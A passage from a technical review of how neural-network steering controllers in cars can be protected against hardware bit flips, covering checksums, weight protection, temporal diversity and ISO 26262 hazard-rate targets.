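Repeating only part of the network takes less computation, and the last layer, where range restriction has little effect, takes the least. In the original Dave, repeating that layer takes ten extra multiplications, compared with 27 million connections in the whole network. Comparing the two results catches a transient fault in that layer but misses any earlier fault, because both calculations start from the same activations.

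*HarDNN* (2020) extends the idea by duplicating the convolutional kernels whose output grids are most sensitive to faults. A mismatch between the two copies of a grid raises an alarm. The next layer can start before the comparison finishes, which reduces the delay.

Soroush and colleagues store three copies of the most important 1% of weights and use the majority value. To find these weights, they work backwards from the network's output, dividing each value among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. With this protection, a digit classifier based on AlexNet lost at most 2% of its accuracy. When they protected the largest weights instead, accuracy fell below 30%.

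The experiments tested only image classifiers, and the faults, as described, struck the critical weights, so the results reveal little about faults in the other 99%. In a steering network, faults in many moderately important weights could each shift the angle by a few degrees. Protecting only the critical 1% would then leave much of the risk.

The sensitive parts may also change with the scene. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024) found that some inputs are far more vulnerable to faults than others. A selection based on straight roads might therefore miss weights that matter in a sharp bend.

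### Checksums on matrix operations

Most of a network's arithmetic can be written as matrix multiplication. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) uses a checksum to verify a multiplication without repeating it. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes how the method works.

Suppose a layer has activations of 2 and 3 and produces three outputs. The weights for the first activation are 1, 4 and 0, and those for the second are 2, −1 and 5. The outputs are 8, 5 and 15, which add up to 28. The checksum calculates the same total from the sums of the weights, which are 5 for the first activation and 6 for the second, so 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 28. If a fault changes the middle output from 5 to 7, the outputs add up to 30, and the difference of 2 from the checksum reveals the error.

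Another checksum locates the wrong output. The software multiplies each output by its position (1, 2 or 3) and adds the results. The correct total is 63 and the faulty one is 67, a difference of 4. Dividing 4 by the difference of 2 in the unweighted sum gives position 2, and subtracting 2 from that output corrects it. This works if only one output in the row is wrong.

A checksum catches a corrupted weight only if the software added up the weights before the fault. If the weight of 4 becomes 6, the outputs add up to 32, but row sums from before the fault still give 28, so the check detects the error. If the software adds up the rows again after the fault, both calculations give 32 and the check misses the error. Checksums also miss errors in the incoming activations, which affect both calculations equally, and errors in operations such as ReLU and pooling.

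With integers, both ways of computing a total agree exactly as long as no sum overflows, so any difference indicates a fault. An 8-bit steering network could therefore use a threshold of zero. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the totals differ even without a fault, so the threshold must be larger than those differences. Gao and colleagues calculate it from the mean, maximum and minimum of each row of values. Their thresholds were 7 to 20 times the actual rounding error in FP32 and 48 to 158 times in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. An earlier method's thresholds were up to 4,200 times too large.

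In tests by Gao and colleagues, the method raised no false alarms and caught every flip in the top five exponent bits of BF16 numbers. It slowed the multiplications by about 12% on average. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports a similar average overhead, 10.5%, for checksums in the transformer networks that language models use. Gao and colleagues also found that checking a result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller, but this requires changing the code that performs the multiplication.

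An independent test of a simpler checksum gave weaker results. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free BF16 multiplications and set the threshold to allow one false alarm per million multiplications. The checksum caught 304 of 400 bit flips in the exponent (76%), below the 90% target Khosla had set in advance, and none of 600 flips in the lowest three fraction bits. Flips in those three bits changed a value by at most about 3%. If the affected value contributes 10 degrees to the steering angle, a 3% error changes the angle by about 0.3 degrees, so most such misses would do little harm.

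Faults in real hardware may be harder to catch. Khosla cites a study of 15 faulty production machines in which checksums missed the silent corruption on 14, apparently because the errors were small enough to look like rounding. The calibration study also found that simply comparing the difference with the threshold missed some of the most extreme faults, because the difference was no longer a finite number. A NaN, for example, is never greater than any threshold, so the software has to test for it separately.

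How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds. With eight matrix multiplications per frame, as in Dave, one false alarm per million multiplications amounts to almost one per hour of driving. That rate hardly matters if the software repeats the layer, but it would be unacceptable if the car handed control to the driver each time. *ReaLM* (2025) avoids needless repeats in language models by ignoring errors that the model can tolerate. A steering network tolerates fewer errors, so it would need its own tests to determine which ones to ignore.

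### Protecting the stored weights

A corrupted weight is easier to detect than a wrong activation because a weight's correct value never changes during a drive. A check only has to detect whether the stored bits have changed, so it works the same way whether the network outputs a label or a steering angle.

Parity adds one bit to a group of bits. It can detect any odd number of flipped bits but can't correct them. SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting) memory needs 12.5% more storage. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *SAVE* that many ordinary graphics processors have no error-correcting memory.

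Mubarik and colleagues propose saving storage by matching protection to each bit's importance, with full SECDED for the sign and exponent, weaker correction for the high fraction bits and none for the lowest ones. They estimate that this saves 37.5% to 62.5% of the error-correction overhead, depending on the network. In FP16, the smaller saving leaves six fraction bits unprotected, and a single flip in these changes a weight by at most about 3%. A 62.5% saving would leave all ten fraction bits unprotected, so one flip could turn 0.5 into 0.75. Such a change may not alter a classifier's label, but it would shift a steering angle. None of the 16 networks they tested was a controller.

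The method in *SANAI* protects the highest bits of the weights in sensitive layers with a stronger code, which can correct up to 12 wrong bits in a group. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so it needs no extra memory. Image classifiers and language models stayed within about one percentage point of their normal accuracy even with 12% of the bits flipped. The extra circuit takes up 0.41% of the chip area.

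These results assume that errors occur only in the protected layers, not in those that hold the check bits. Hiding the check bits also changes many weights by up to one step. This had no visible effect on accuracy in the tests. In a steering network, however, it would slightly change the angle on every frame, and a designer would have to measure by how much.

Software can also detect changed weights without special memory. *LM-Fix* (2025) missed a very small fraction of single-bit flips in language models while using less than 1 kilobyte of extra memory. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and did not meaningfully affect the quality of the models' output. Such flips would probably also change a steering angle very little, but nobody appears to have tested this.

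The simplest repair is to reload all the weights from a clean copy at regular intervals. Dave's weights take up about 1 megabyte in FP32, so reloading them is quick. If the system reloads them every minute, a corrupted weight stays in use for 30 seconds on average instead of for the rest of the drive. That is still far too long for the worst faults, since the bit flips that Zhao and colleagues chose to steer openpilot to the right caused a crash after 2.93 seconds on average.

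Checking the weights on every frame is harder for a large network. Cinque's three parts have about 382 million parameters in total. At two bytes each and 20 frames per second, the system would have to read about 15 gigabytes of weights per second just for the check. Checking a twentieth of the weights on each frame would cover them all once a second. Reloading the weights from a copy doesn't help if the copy is also wrong, or if a permanent defect corrupts them again.

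### SAVE

Zheng and colleagues built SAVE to combine several of these methods on the small graphics processors in cars, drones and satellites. Some of these chips have a few megabytes of protected memory, but that is too little to hold a whole network, and moving all the values in and out of it would make the network over 1,000 times slower. SAVE uses this memory only for the values that most need protection.

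Before the network runs, the software calculates the possible range of each internal value and sorts its bits into three groups:

- **Robust bits** can flip without a meaningful effect, for example because they change the value by less than 0.00001 or because ReLU will turn it into zero anyway.
- **Ranging bits** can't flip without pushing the value out of its range. If a value must lie between 0.5 and 1, its sign and exponent bits in FP32 are always the same, so a range check catches any flip in them.
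- **Vulnerable bits** are all the rest. A flip can leave the value in its normal range, so SAVE keeps these values in protected memory where possible and otherwise recalculates them, mostly on the main processor.

The weights stay in ordinary memory. After each layer runs, SAVE copies that layer's weights back to the main processor and compares them with a clean copy while the next layer runs. If it finds an error, it restarts from the faulty layer.

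SAVE made the networks about 8% slower on average, while TMR made them take three times as long. SAVE also used 20% more of the main processor's capacity. Zheng and colleagues tested SAVE with simulated bit flips and assumed 6 megabytes of protected memory. A ResNet-50 image classifier kept its accuracy after 4,096 flips with SAVE, but fell below 5% accuracy after three consecutive flips without protection.

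The SAVE paper reports an equally good result for Decision Transformer, a network that chooses actions, and also tests SAVE on two robot-control networks, CogACT and RDT. However, an action counted as correct if the robot could physically carry it out. By that standard, a steering command that was off by 60 degrees would count as correct, since the wheel can turn that far. The robot results therefore don't show that SAVE prevents wrong commands that look normal.

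SAVE looks more promising because it checks weights and internal values rather than labels. It also held up in a scan of a ResNet-18 classifier, where none of the 286 million weight bits it marked as robust turned out to matter. The same scan on a steering network could measure how far each bit flip moves the steering angle.

SAVE covers only bit flips in graphics memory. Zheng and colleagues assume that the graphics processor's registers and caches, the main processor's memory and the clean copy of the weights are free of errors. Their comparison also puts error-correcting memory at a disadvantage, because they count a detected double error that stops the program as zero accuracy. In a car with a backup system, stopping on a detected error is much better than continuing with an undetected one.

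### Limits on change and motion

A car can't change direction instantly, so its correct steering angle usually changes little from one frame to the next. A steering command that jumps by 60 degrees in a twentieth of a second is almost certainly wrong. An image classifier's labels have no natural distance between them, and its output can correctly switch from "truck" to "bird" when the truck leaves the picture.

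The simplest check limits how fast the command may change. If the steering motor can turn the wheel by 200 degrees per second, a change of more than 10 degrees between frames at 20 frames per second is suspicious. Suppose the correct commands are 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 degrees, and a corrupted weight adds 8 degrees from the second frame on. The network outputs 1.5, 10.0, 10.5 and 11.0. The check misses the fault because the jump of 8.5 degrees is within the limit and later commands change as smoothly as before. If the weight was already wrong at the start of the drive, there is no jump to detect.

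A check based on a motion model can take speed into account. In the simple vehicle model, the sideways acceleration is *v*² tan *φ* / *L*, where *v* is the speed, *φ* is the angle of the front wheels and *L* is the wheelbase. If the system allows up to 3 m/s², the steering wheel may turn about 69 degrees at 10 m/s but only 11 degrees at 25 m/s. The check therefore rejects a 26-degree command on a motorway but accepts it in a car park. An error just under the limit still moves a car on a straight road about 1.5 metres sideways in one second.

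Comparing the command with the car's measured motion can reveal a faulty steering motor but not a faulty network, because a car with a faulty network still turns as commanded. To detect a steady error in the network, the system needs independent information about where the car should be, such as a lane position that a separate program computes from another sensor.

### Alternate camera frames

DiverseAV, the system from Jha and colleagues' study of temporal data diversity, runs two copies of the driving software, called agents, on alternate camera frames. Because each agent processes only half the frames, the two together need about as much computing time as a single agent. The scene hardly changes between successive frames, so the two agents' commands should be similar.

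A small change in the scene can change many of the bits that represent it. If a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in each of its three colours, 18 of its 24 bits change. In real driving images, a median of 8 bits per pixel changed. A permanent hardware defect therefore tends to affect the two agents differently, even though they share a chip.

The alarm thresholds are based on the largest fault-free differences in steering, throttle and brake recorded on long simulated drives. The steering threshold depends on how fast the car is turning and how quickly that rate is changing. The system also averages the difference over several frames so that a brief disagreement, such as one agent starting to brake first, doesn't cause an alarm.

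They then injected faults into the graphics processor's instructions in three dangerous traffic situations. The network predicted points along the path ahead, and a PID controller turned them into commands. A fault counted as hazardous if it caused an accident or moved the car more than 2 metres from its normal path. In the table, precision is the share of alarms raised by hazardous faults, and recall is the share of hazardous faults that raised an alarm.

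| Comparison | Precision | Recall | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with its own previous command | 0.17 | 0.52 | none |
| Two agents, same frames | 0.18 | 0.84 | twice the processors and memory |
| Two agents, alternate frames | 0.87 | 0.87 | twice the memory |

A single agent's previous command was a poor reference for detecting a wrong command. Normal driving includes sudden changes, such as switching from throttle to brake, and the controller can smooth out the signs of a fault.

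Full duplication, in which two agents receive the same frames, detected most hazards, but over 80% of its alarms were for faults that did no harm. Healthy agents given the same input agree closely, so their learned thresholds are tight. Agents given alternate frames normally differ more, so their thresholds are looser and fewer harmless faults trigger alarms. Looser thresholds might also have made full duplication more precise, so the table doesn't show that alternating frames is better in itself.

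Neither of the two-agent systems raised an alarm in the fault-free test drives. DiverseAV usually warned well over a second before a collision. Jha and colleagues put the chance of a missed hazard at about 0.001, based on 4 misses in 3,189 experiments, but most of those experiments were harmless. They list only 37 hazardous runs with DiverseAV, so it missed roughly one hazard in nine.

The experiments left out memory faults because the researchers assumed that error-correcting memory would handle them. If each agent has its own copy of the weights, a bit flip in one copy makes the agents' commands differ, and DiverseAV could detect it. If the agents share one copy to save memory, a corrupted weight could add the same 5 degrees to both commands, and the difference between them would stay close to zero while the car drifted out of its lane.

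## What a safety case for a learned controller needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For hardware faults in a car, it has to cover how often faults occur and how often they lead to dangerous motion. An SDC rate is only one factor, because it is calculated given that a fault has already happened.

### The 10 FIT target

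Engineers measure fault rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. The target in ISO 26262 is narrower than the common shorthand that it allows a car no more than 10 FIT.

Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer first defines safety goals, such as "the steering must not take the car out of its lane unintentionally". Each goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The level depends on how serious the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the standard's hardware targets for levels B to D.

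| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | PMHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 FIT |

PMHF, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures, relates to the probability that a random hardware failure violates a safety goal, according to In Compliance Magazine. The 10 FIT target therefore applies to one safety goal at ASIL D, not to every failure in the car. A chip can have thousands of bit flips per billion hours and still meet the target if the system masks, corrects or safely handles nearly all of them.

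*Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) describes the metric as an average over the system's operational lifetime. At 10 FIT, a car that runs for 10,000 hours has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hardware failure that violates the safety goal. A fleet of a million such cars would have about 100 violations.

The other two metrics are shares of the hardware's failure rate. The single-point fault metric is the share from faults that don't violate the safety goal directly. The latent fault metric is the share of those faults that can't stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous. A design can meet one target and miss another. For example, if a steering computer has 6,000 FIT of raw faults, a single-point fault metric of 99% leaves 60 FIT of direct violations, six times the PMHF target.

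Infineon describes PMHF as one of two methods that the standard permits. The other evaluates each cause of a violation separately. Both methods cover only faults. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018) excludes a system's nominal performance from its scope, so the Comma.ai model's average error of 12.6 degrees without any fault would fall under other standards.

### Guidance on AI in cars and aircraft

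ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for networks that perform badly without a fault. According to ISO, its scope explicitly includes random hardware errors in AI elements such as a trained model.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify a tolerance for a steering network. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers must build an assurance argument for each project, so they have to justify their own steering tolerance. Judging by the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft, an annex on gaps in ISO 26262 adapts the parts on systems and software but not the part on hardware, so the FIT targets appear to apply to AI chips unchanged. ISO now lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and the hardware part of ISO 26262 as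 due for revision.

Aviation rules for machine learning are still in preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to extend this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) presented the first proposal alongside a draft third issue of its AI concept paper. The second issue of the concept paper covers applications that assist people or work with them, but not systems that act without human supervision.

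The industry standard for aircraft systems with machine learning is also late. In August 2025, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were still drafting their joint guidelines, which they aimed to publish in June 2026.

EASA's earlier research with the company Daedalean is more specific about hardware. It treats as fundamental the requirement that a network's performance guarantees still hold after the network moves from the development environment to the operational platform. A later addition to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* examines whether graphics processors can comply with the agency's existing guidance on airborne hardware, and identifies several challenges. By the same principle, testing a steering network for faults in FP32 on a workstation gives weak evidence if the car runs the network in 8-bit integers on a different chip.

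### From a fault rate to a hazard rate

Four numbers link a fault-injection experiment to a FIT target:

hazard rate = *λ* × *p* × *h* × (1 − *c*)

Here *λ* is the raw fault rate, *p* is the share of faults that push the output beyond the tolerance, *h* is the share of those that cause a hazard, and *c* is the share of hazardous faults that the system detects and handles in time. A hazard means that the car violates the safety goal, for example by leaving its lane, whether or not it crashes.

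"In time" can mean within half a second, as in the earlier example of a 2-degree front-wheel error at 25 m/s. A check that runs once a minute would therefore add almost nothing to *c*.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the raw fault rate is 6,000 FIT, the system handles 90% of hazardous faults in time, and 1,000 injected faults give the following results.

| Error at the steering wheel | Faults | Faults that cause a hazard |
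|---|---|---|
| up to 5° | 900 | 0 |
| 5–15° | 40 | 2 |
| 15–60° | 30 | 6 |
| over 60° | 30 | 12 |

At a tolerance of 5 degrees, 100 of the 1,000 faults count as failures, and 20 of those 100 are hazardous. The hazard rate is 6,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 12 FIT, which is over the ASIL D target.

The next table varies only the tolerance. The third column uses the 20% hazard share measured at 5 degrees throughout. The fourth uses a hazard share recalculated for the faults that still count as failures at each tolerance.

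| Tolerance | Faults beyond it | Hazard rate, share kept at 20% | Hazard rate, share recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 10% | 12 FIT | 12 FIT |
| 15° | 6% | 7.2 FIT | 10.8 FIT |
| 60° | 3% | 3.6 FIT | 7.2 FIT |

The car is equally dangerous in every row. The design appears to meet the target at a tolerance of 60 degrees because that tolerance excludes the eight hazardous faults with smaller errors. Keeping the old hazard share makes the result even more misleading, because large errors are more often hazardous than small ones.

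An engineer with no data on hazards could treat every failure as a hazard. The rate would then be 60 FIT at a tolerance of 5 degrees and 18 FIT at 60 degrees, so the choice of tolerance would matter even more.

How much it matters also depends on the size of the errors. If we take *p* from the BinFI results and leave everything else unchanged, raising the tolerance from 5 to 60 degrees would lower the hazard rate by 23% for Dave and 34% for Comma.ai, compared with 70% in the third column of the table.

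### The Ethos-U55 accelerator

The SDC rates of 10% or 50% in software experiments don't account for how rarely faults occur, so they can make neural networks seem to fail constantly. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues included the rarity of faults in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm’s Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*. The Ethos-U55 is a small chip design for running neural networks. They ran two image classifiers and a speech recogniser on a simulation of its circuits and injected more than two million faults per network.

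They combined the results with published rates of bit flips in flip-flops, the circuits that each hold one bit. The resulting SDC rates were very low, around 10<sup>−16</sup> to 10<sup>−15</sup> per inference. Without extra protection, all four versions of the chip met the targets for ASIL B and C but missed the one for ASIL D. (The paper's introduction puts the rates below 0.1 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, but its results put them at or above this value, and only the results fit the conclusion about ASIL D.)

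To convert a rate per inference to a rate per hour, multiply it by the number of inferences per hour. A steering network at 30 frames per second runs 108,000 times an hour, so a rate of 0.1 × 10<sup>−15</sup> becomes

0.1 × 10<sup>−15</sup> × 108,000 = 1.08 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per hour

or about 0.011 FIT.

Tyagi and colleagues instead assumed that the chip runs continuously and takes 0.3 milliseconds per inference, or 12 million inferences per hour. The same rate then becomes 1.2 FIT, which is their ASIL D limit for the smallest version. They assumed this version would take up 12% of a self-driving computer chip, so they allotted it 12% of the 10 FIT. (The paper prints the limit as 0.12 failures per billion hours, which seems ten times too low.) ISO 26262 sets its target for a safety goal, so this split by chip area is an engineering convention.

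At a lower frame rate, the unprotected versions could meet the ASIL D limit. They met the ASIL C target, which is ten times looser, so they exceeded the ASIL D limit by less than a factor of ten. At 30 frames per second, the chip would run 111 times fewer inferences than the study assumed, and all four versions would pass. This holds only if flips between frames do no harm, but a flip in a register that stores settings could persist until the next frame.

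The assumed 0.3 milliseconds also looks too short for ResNet-18, one of the two classifiers. The standard version needs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image, which would take at least 7 milliseconds on the largest Ethos-U55, with 256 multipliers running at 1 GHz. If each inference took longer, fewer would run per hour, so the limit per inference would be looser.

The study also compared ways to reach ASIL D. The blocks most sensitive to faults were the one that directs the flow of data and the one that decodes the weights. Duplicating these two and using sturdier flip-flops in most of the others was enough to reach it in the smaller versions. The extra chip area was 38% according to the abstract and 53% in the detailed results for the speech recogniser, compared with about 100% for duplicating everything.

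These results are good evidence that a chip can have a low hazard rate even if a large share of faults corrupts the output. They cover only transient faults outside the memory, which the researchers assumed was already protected, and they leave out crashes.

### Why a classifier's rate doesn't carry over

The Ethos-U55 rates would not apply to a steering network on the same chip. A fault in one of the image classifiers counted only if it changed the label, but many other faults probably shifted the output numbers without changing the label. Tyagi and colleagues note that silent corruption must be defined separately for each task.

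In the AlexNet tests by Li and colleagues, about 18 times as many faults reached the end of the network as changed the label. If the same ratio held on the Ethos-U55, 0.011 FIT would become about 0.2 FIT for a steering network that tolerates no change in its output.

A fixed conversion factor would be unreliable, though. Using the classifiers' 0.44% from the Ranger tests as an estimate for a protected steering network would be about right for Comma.ai but wrong by a factor of 17 for Dave. An engineer can only find out which case applies by testing the steering network itself.

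The share of failures that cause a hazard doesn't carry over from classifiers to steering networks either. For a classifier, it depends on which labels the fault confuses and how the planner reacts to them, while for a steering network it depends on the size, direction and duration of the error.

### Evidence for a steering network

The tolerance should come from the car's motion. Suppose the safety goal is to stay within 0.80 metres of the lane's centre, the limit that Jha and colleagues used. The simple vehicle model then gives the largest front-wheel error *φ* that a car can have for a time *t*:

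tan *φ* = 2*Ly* / (*v*² *t*²)

where *y* is 0.80 metres, *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the axles. The table converts the result to degrees at the steering wheel, again assuming 2.7 metres between the axles and a steering ratio of 15 to 1.

| Duration of the error | At 10 m/s | At 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 147° | 24° |
| 1 s | 37° | 6° |
| 2 s | 9° | 1.5° |

The duration includes the time the system needs to detect the fault and correct the steering, so faster detection allows a looser tolerance. The figures are upper limits because a car that has drifted the full 0.80 metres is still pointing out of its lane, and they don't allow for the network's ordinary errors.

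Because the tolerance varies so much, an experiment should record the whole distribution of deviations to the left and right. An engineer can then apply the tolerance for any speed or car without repeating the experiment.

The tests must also separate faults by how long they last, because each kind occurs at a different raw rate and a different share of each is hazardous. Suppose faults lasting one frame occur at 1,000 FIT and 0.01% of them are hazardous. They add 0.1 FIT to the total. Suppose uncorrected weight faults occur at only 100 FIT, but 2.6% of them are hazardous, as in the random openpilot tests by Schmedding and colleagues. They add 2.6 FIT, which is 26 times as much, even though they are rarer.

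The hazard share also depends on the driving conditions. If an error causes a lane departure in 30% of cases on motorways and 2% in towns, and the car spends 40% of its time on motorways and the rest in towns, the average is 13.2%, but a cautious engineer would use 30%.

A lane departure should count in a comparison with the PMHF target even if the road was empty or a driver could have taken over. The ASIL already accounts for how often the car is in a dangerous situation and whether the driver can prevent the harm, so lowering the hazard share for the same reasons would count those factors twice.

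Finally, the tests need to use the same number format and chip as the car. The BinFI study's fixed-point results are probably too pessimistic for 8-bit integers. Software tests can also be too optimistic, because they don't reproduce faults in the circuits that direct the flow of data, which were among the most sensitive parts of the Ethos-U55. Circuit-level simulation or a beam test can cover these circuits.

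### Weighting failures by severity

The FIT calculation treats all hazards alike. Geissler and colleagues use a formula that also weights each type of fault *i* by its severity:

loss<sub>*i*</sub> = *f<sub>i</sub>* × [(1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*) + (1 − *m<sub>i</sub>*)]

risk = Σ loss<sub>*i*</sub> × severity<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *f* is the probability of the fault, *d* the probability of detecting it and *m* the probability of mitigating it. If *d* and *m* are both zero, the formula makes a loss twice as likely as the fault, which is impossible. If mitigation works only on detected faults, the term in brackets should be 1 − *dm*. For a detection rate of 90% and a mitigation rate of 80%, this gives 0.28 instead of 0.30. The difference is negligible when both rates are close to 100%.

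Geissler and colleagues applied the idea to a classifier for traffic-camera images. They set the severity to 1 if a fault replaced the correct label with that of a less vulnerable road user or the background, such as "car" for a pedestrian, and to 0 for all other mistakes. Without protection, one flip in the sign or exponent of a weight changed the label in 6.8% of cases and made a dangerous change in 2.8% of all cases. For activations, the figures were 2.8% and 2.2%. Weight faults caused 2.4 times as many wrong labels but only 1.3 times the risk, because they often caused other vehicles to be labeled as cars, while activation faults tended to cause objects to be labeled as background.

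A safety case for a steering network needs a measure of severity that grows with the error. Suppose one protection leaves 2% of faults with an error of 10 degrees, while another leaves 0.5% with an error of 90 degrees. At a tolerance of 5 degrees, the second protection has a quarter of the first's SDC rate. But if the severity is 0.1 for a 10-degree error and 1 for a 90-degree error, the risk is 0.2% for the first and 0.5% for the second. The severity values need the same evidence about speed and duration as the tolerance does.

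This weighting is useful for comparing protections, but it can't replace the PMHF target, because severity has already gone into the ASIL.

The wider safety case by Geissler and colleagues also rests on assumptions that a steering network may not meet. It applies to classifiers whose number format has eight exponent bits, which excludes 8-bit integers. When the network produces a NaN or an infinity, the system must be able to repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback, which in a moving car has to be able to steer.

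### Random tests and rare critical bits

Random fault injection is a good way to estimate the average share of faults that are hazardous. If *n* random faults cause no hazards, the true share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In the worked example, the system fails to handle 10% of hazardous faults, so 6,000 FIT would leave 600 FIT unhandled if every fault were hazardous. To stay within 10 FIT, at most 1.67% of faults may be hazardous, and about 180 random tests without a hazard would support that. If the network's allowance were 0.1 FIT, it would take about 18,000 such tests.

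If real faults tend to hit neighbouring bits or a particular circuit, a uniform sample measures the wrong average, however large it is.

Schmedding and colleagues chose 1,000 random faults to obtain an error margin of 3 percentage points. That margin is suitable for estimating a share near 50% but of little use for one near zero. The single accident in their 1,000 random openpilot drives is compatible with a true accident share from about 0.0025% to 0.56%.

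Random tests are also poor at finding rare critical bits. Openpilot's network had 5.8 million convolutional weights, so 1,000 random picks have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 50 most influential.

Leaving these 50 weights out of the tests barely changes the average share of drives in which accidental faults cause hazards. Faults in these weights caused hazards in 22.7% of drives, but a random weight fault hits one of them only about 9 times in a million. They therefore add about 0.0002 percentage points to that average, which was 2.6% in the random tests.

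If an attacker can choose which bits to corrupt, the chance that a fault is hazardous rises from 9 in a million to certainty. The raw fault rate no longer applies either, since the attacker decides when a fault occurs. If the attacker can cause faults but not aim them, for example by lowering the chip's voltage, random tests can still estimate what share of faults would be hazardous, but the natural fault rate doesn't predict how often faults will occur.

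For deliberate faults, the safety case therefore needs a security argument instead of a probability. It has to show that an attacker can't reach the memory, or that the system would detect a changed weight before the car leaves its lane, whichever bits the attacker picks.
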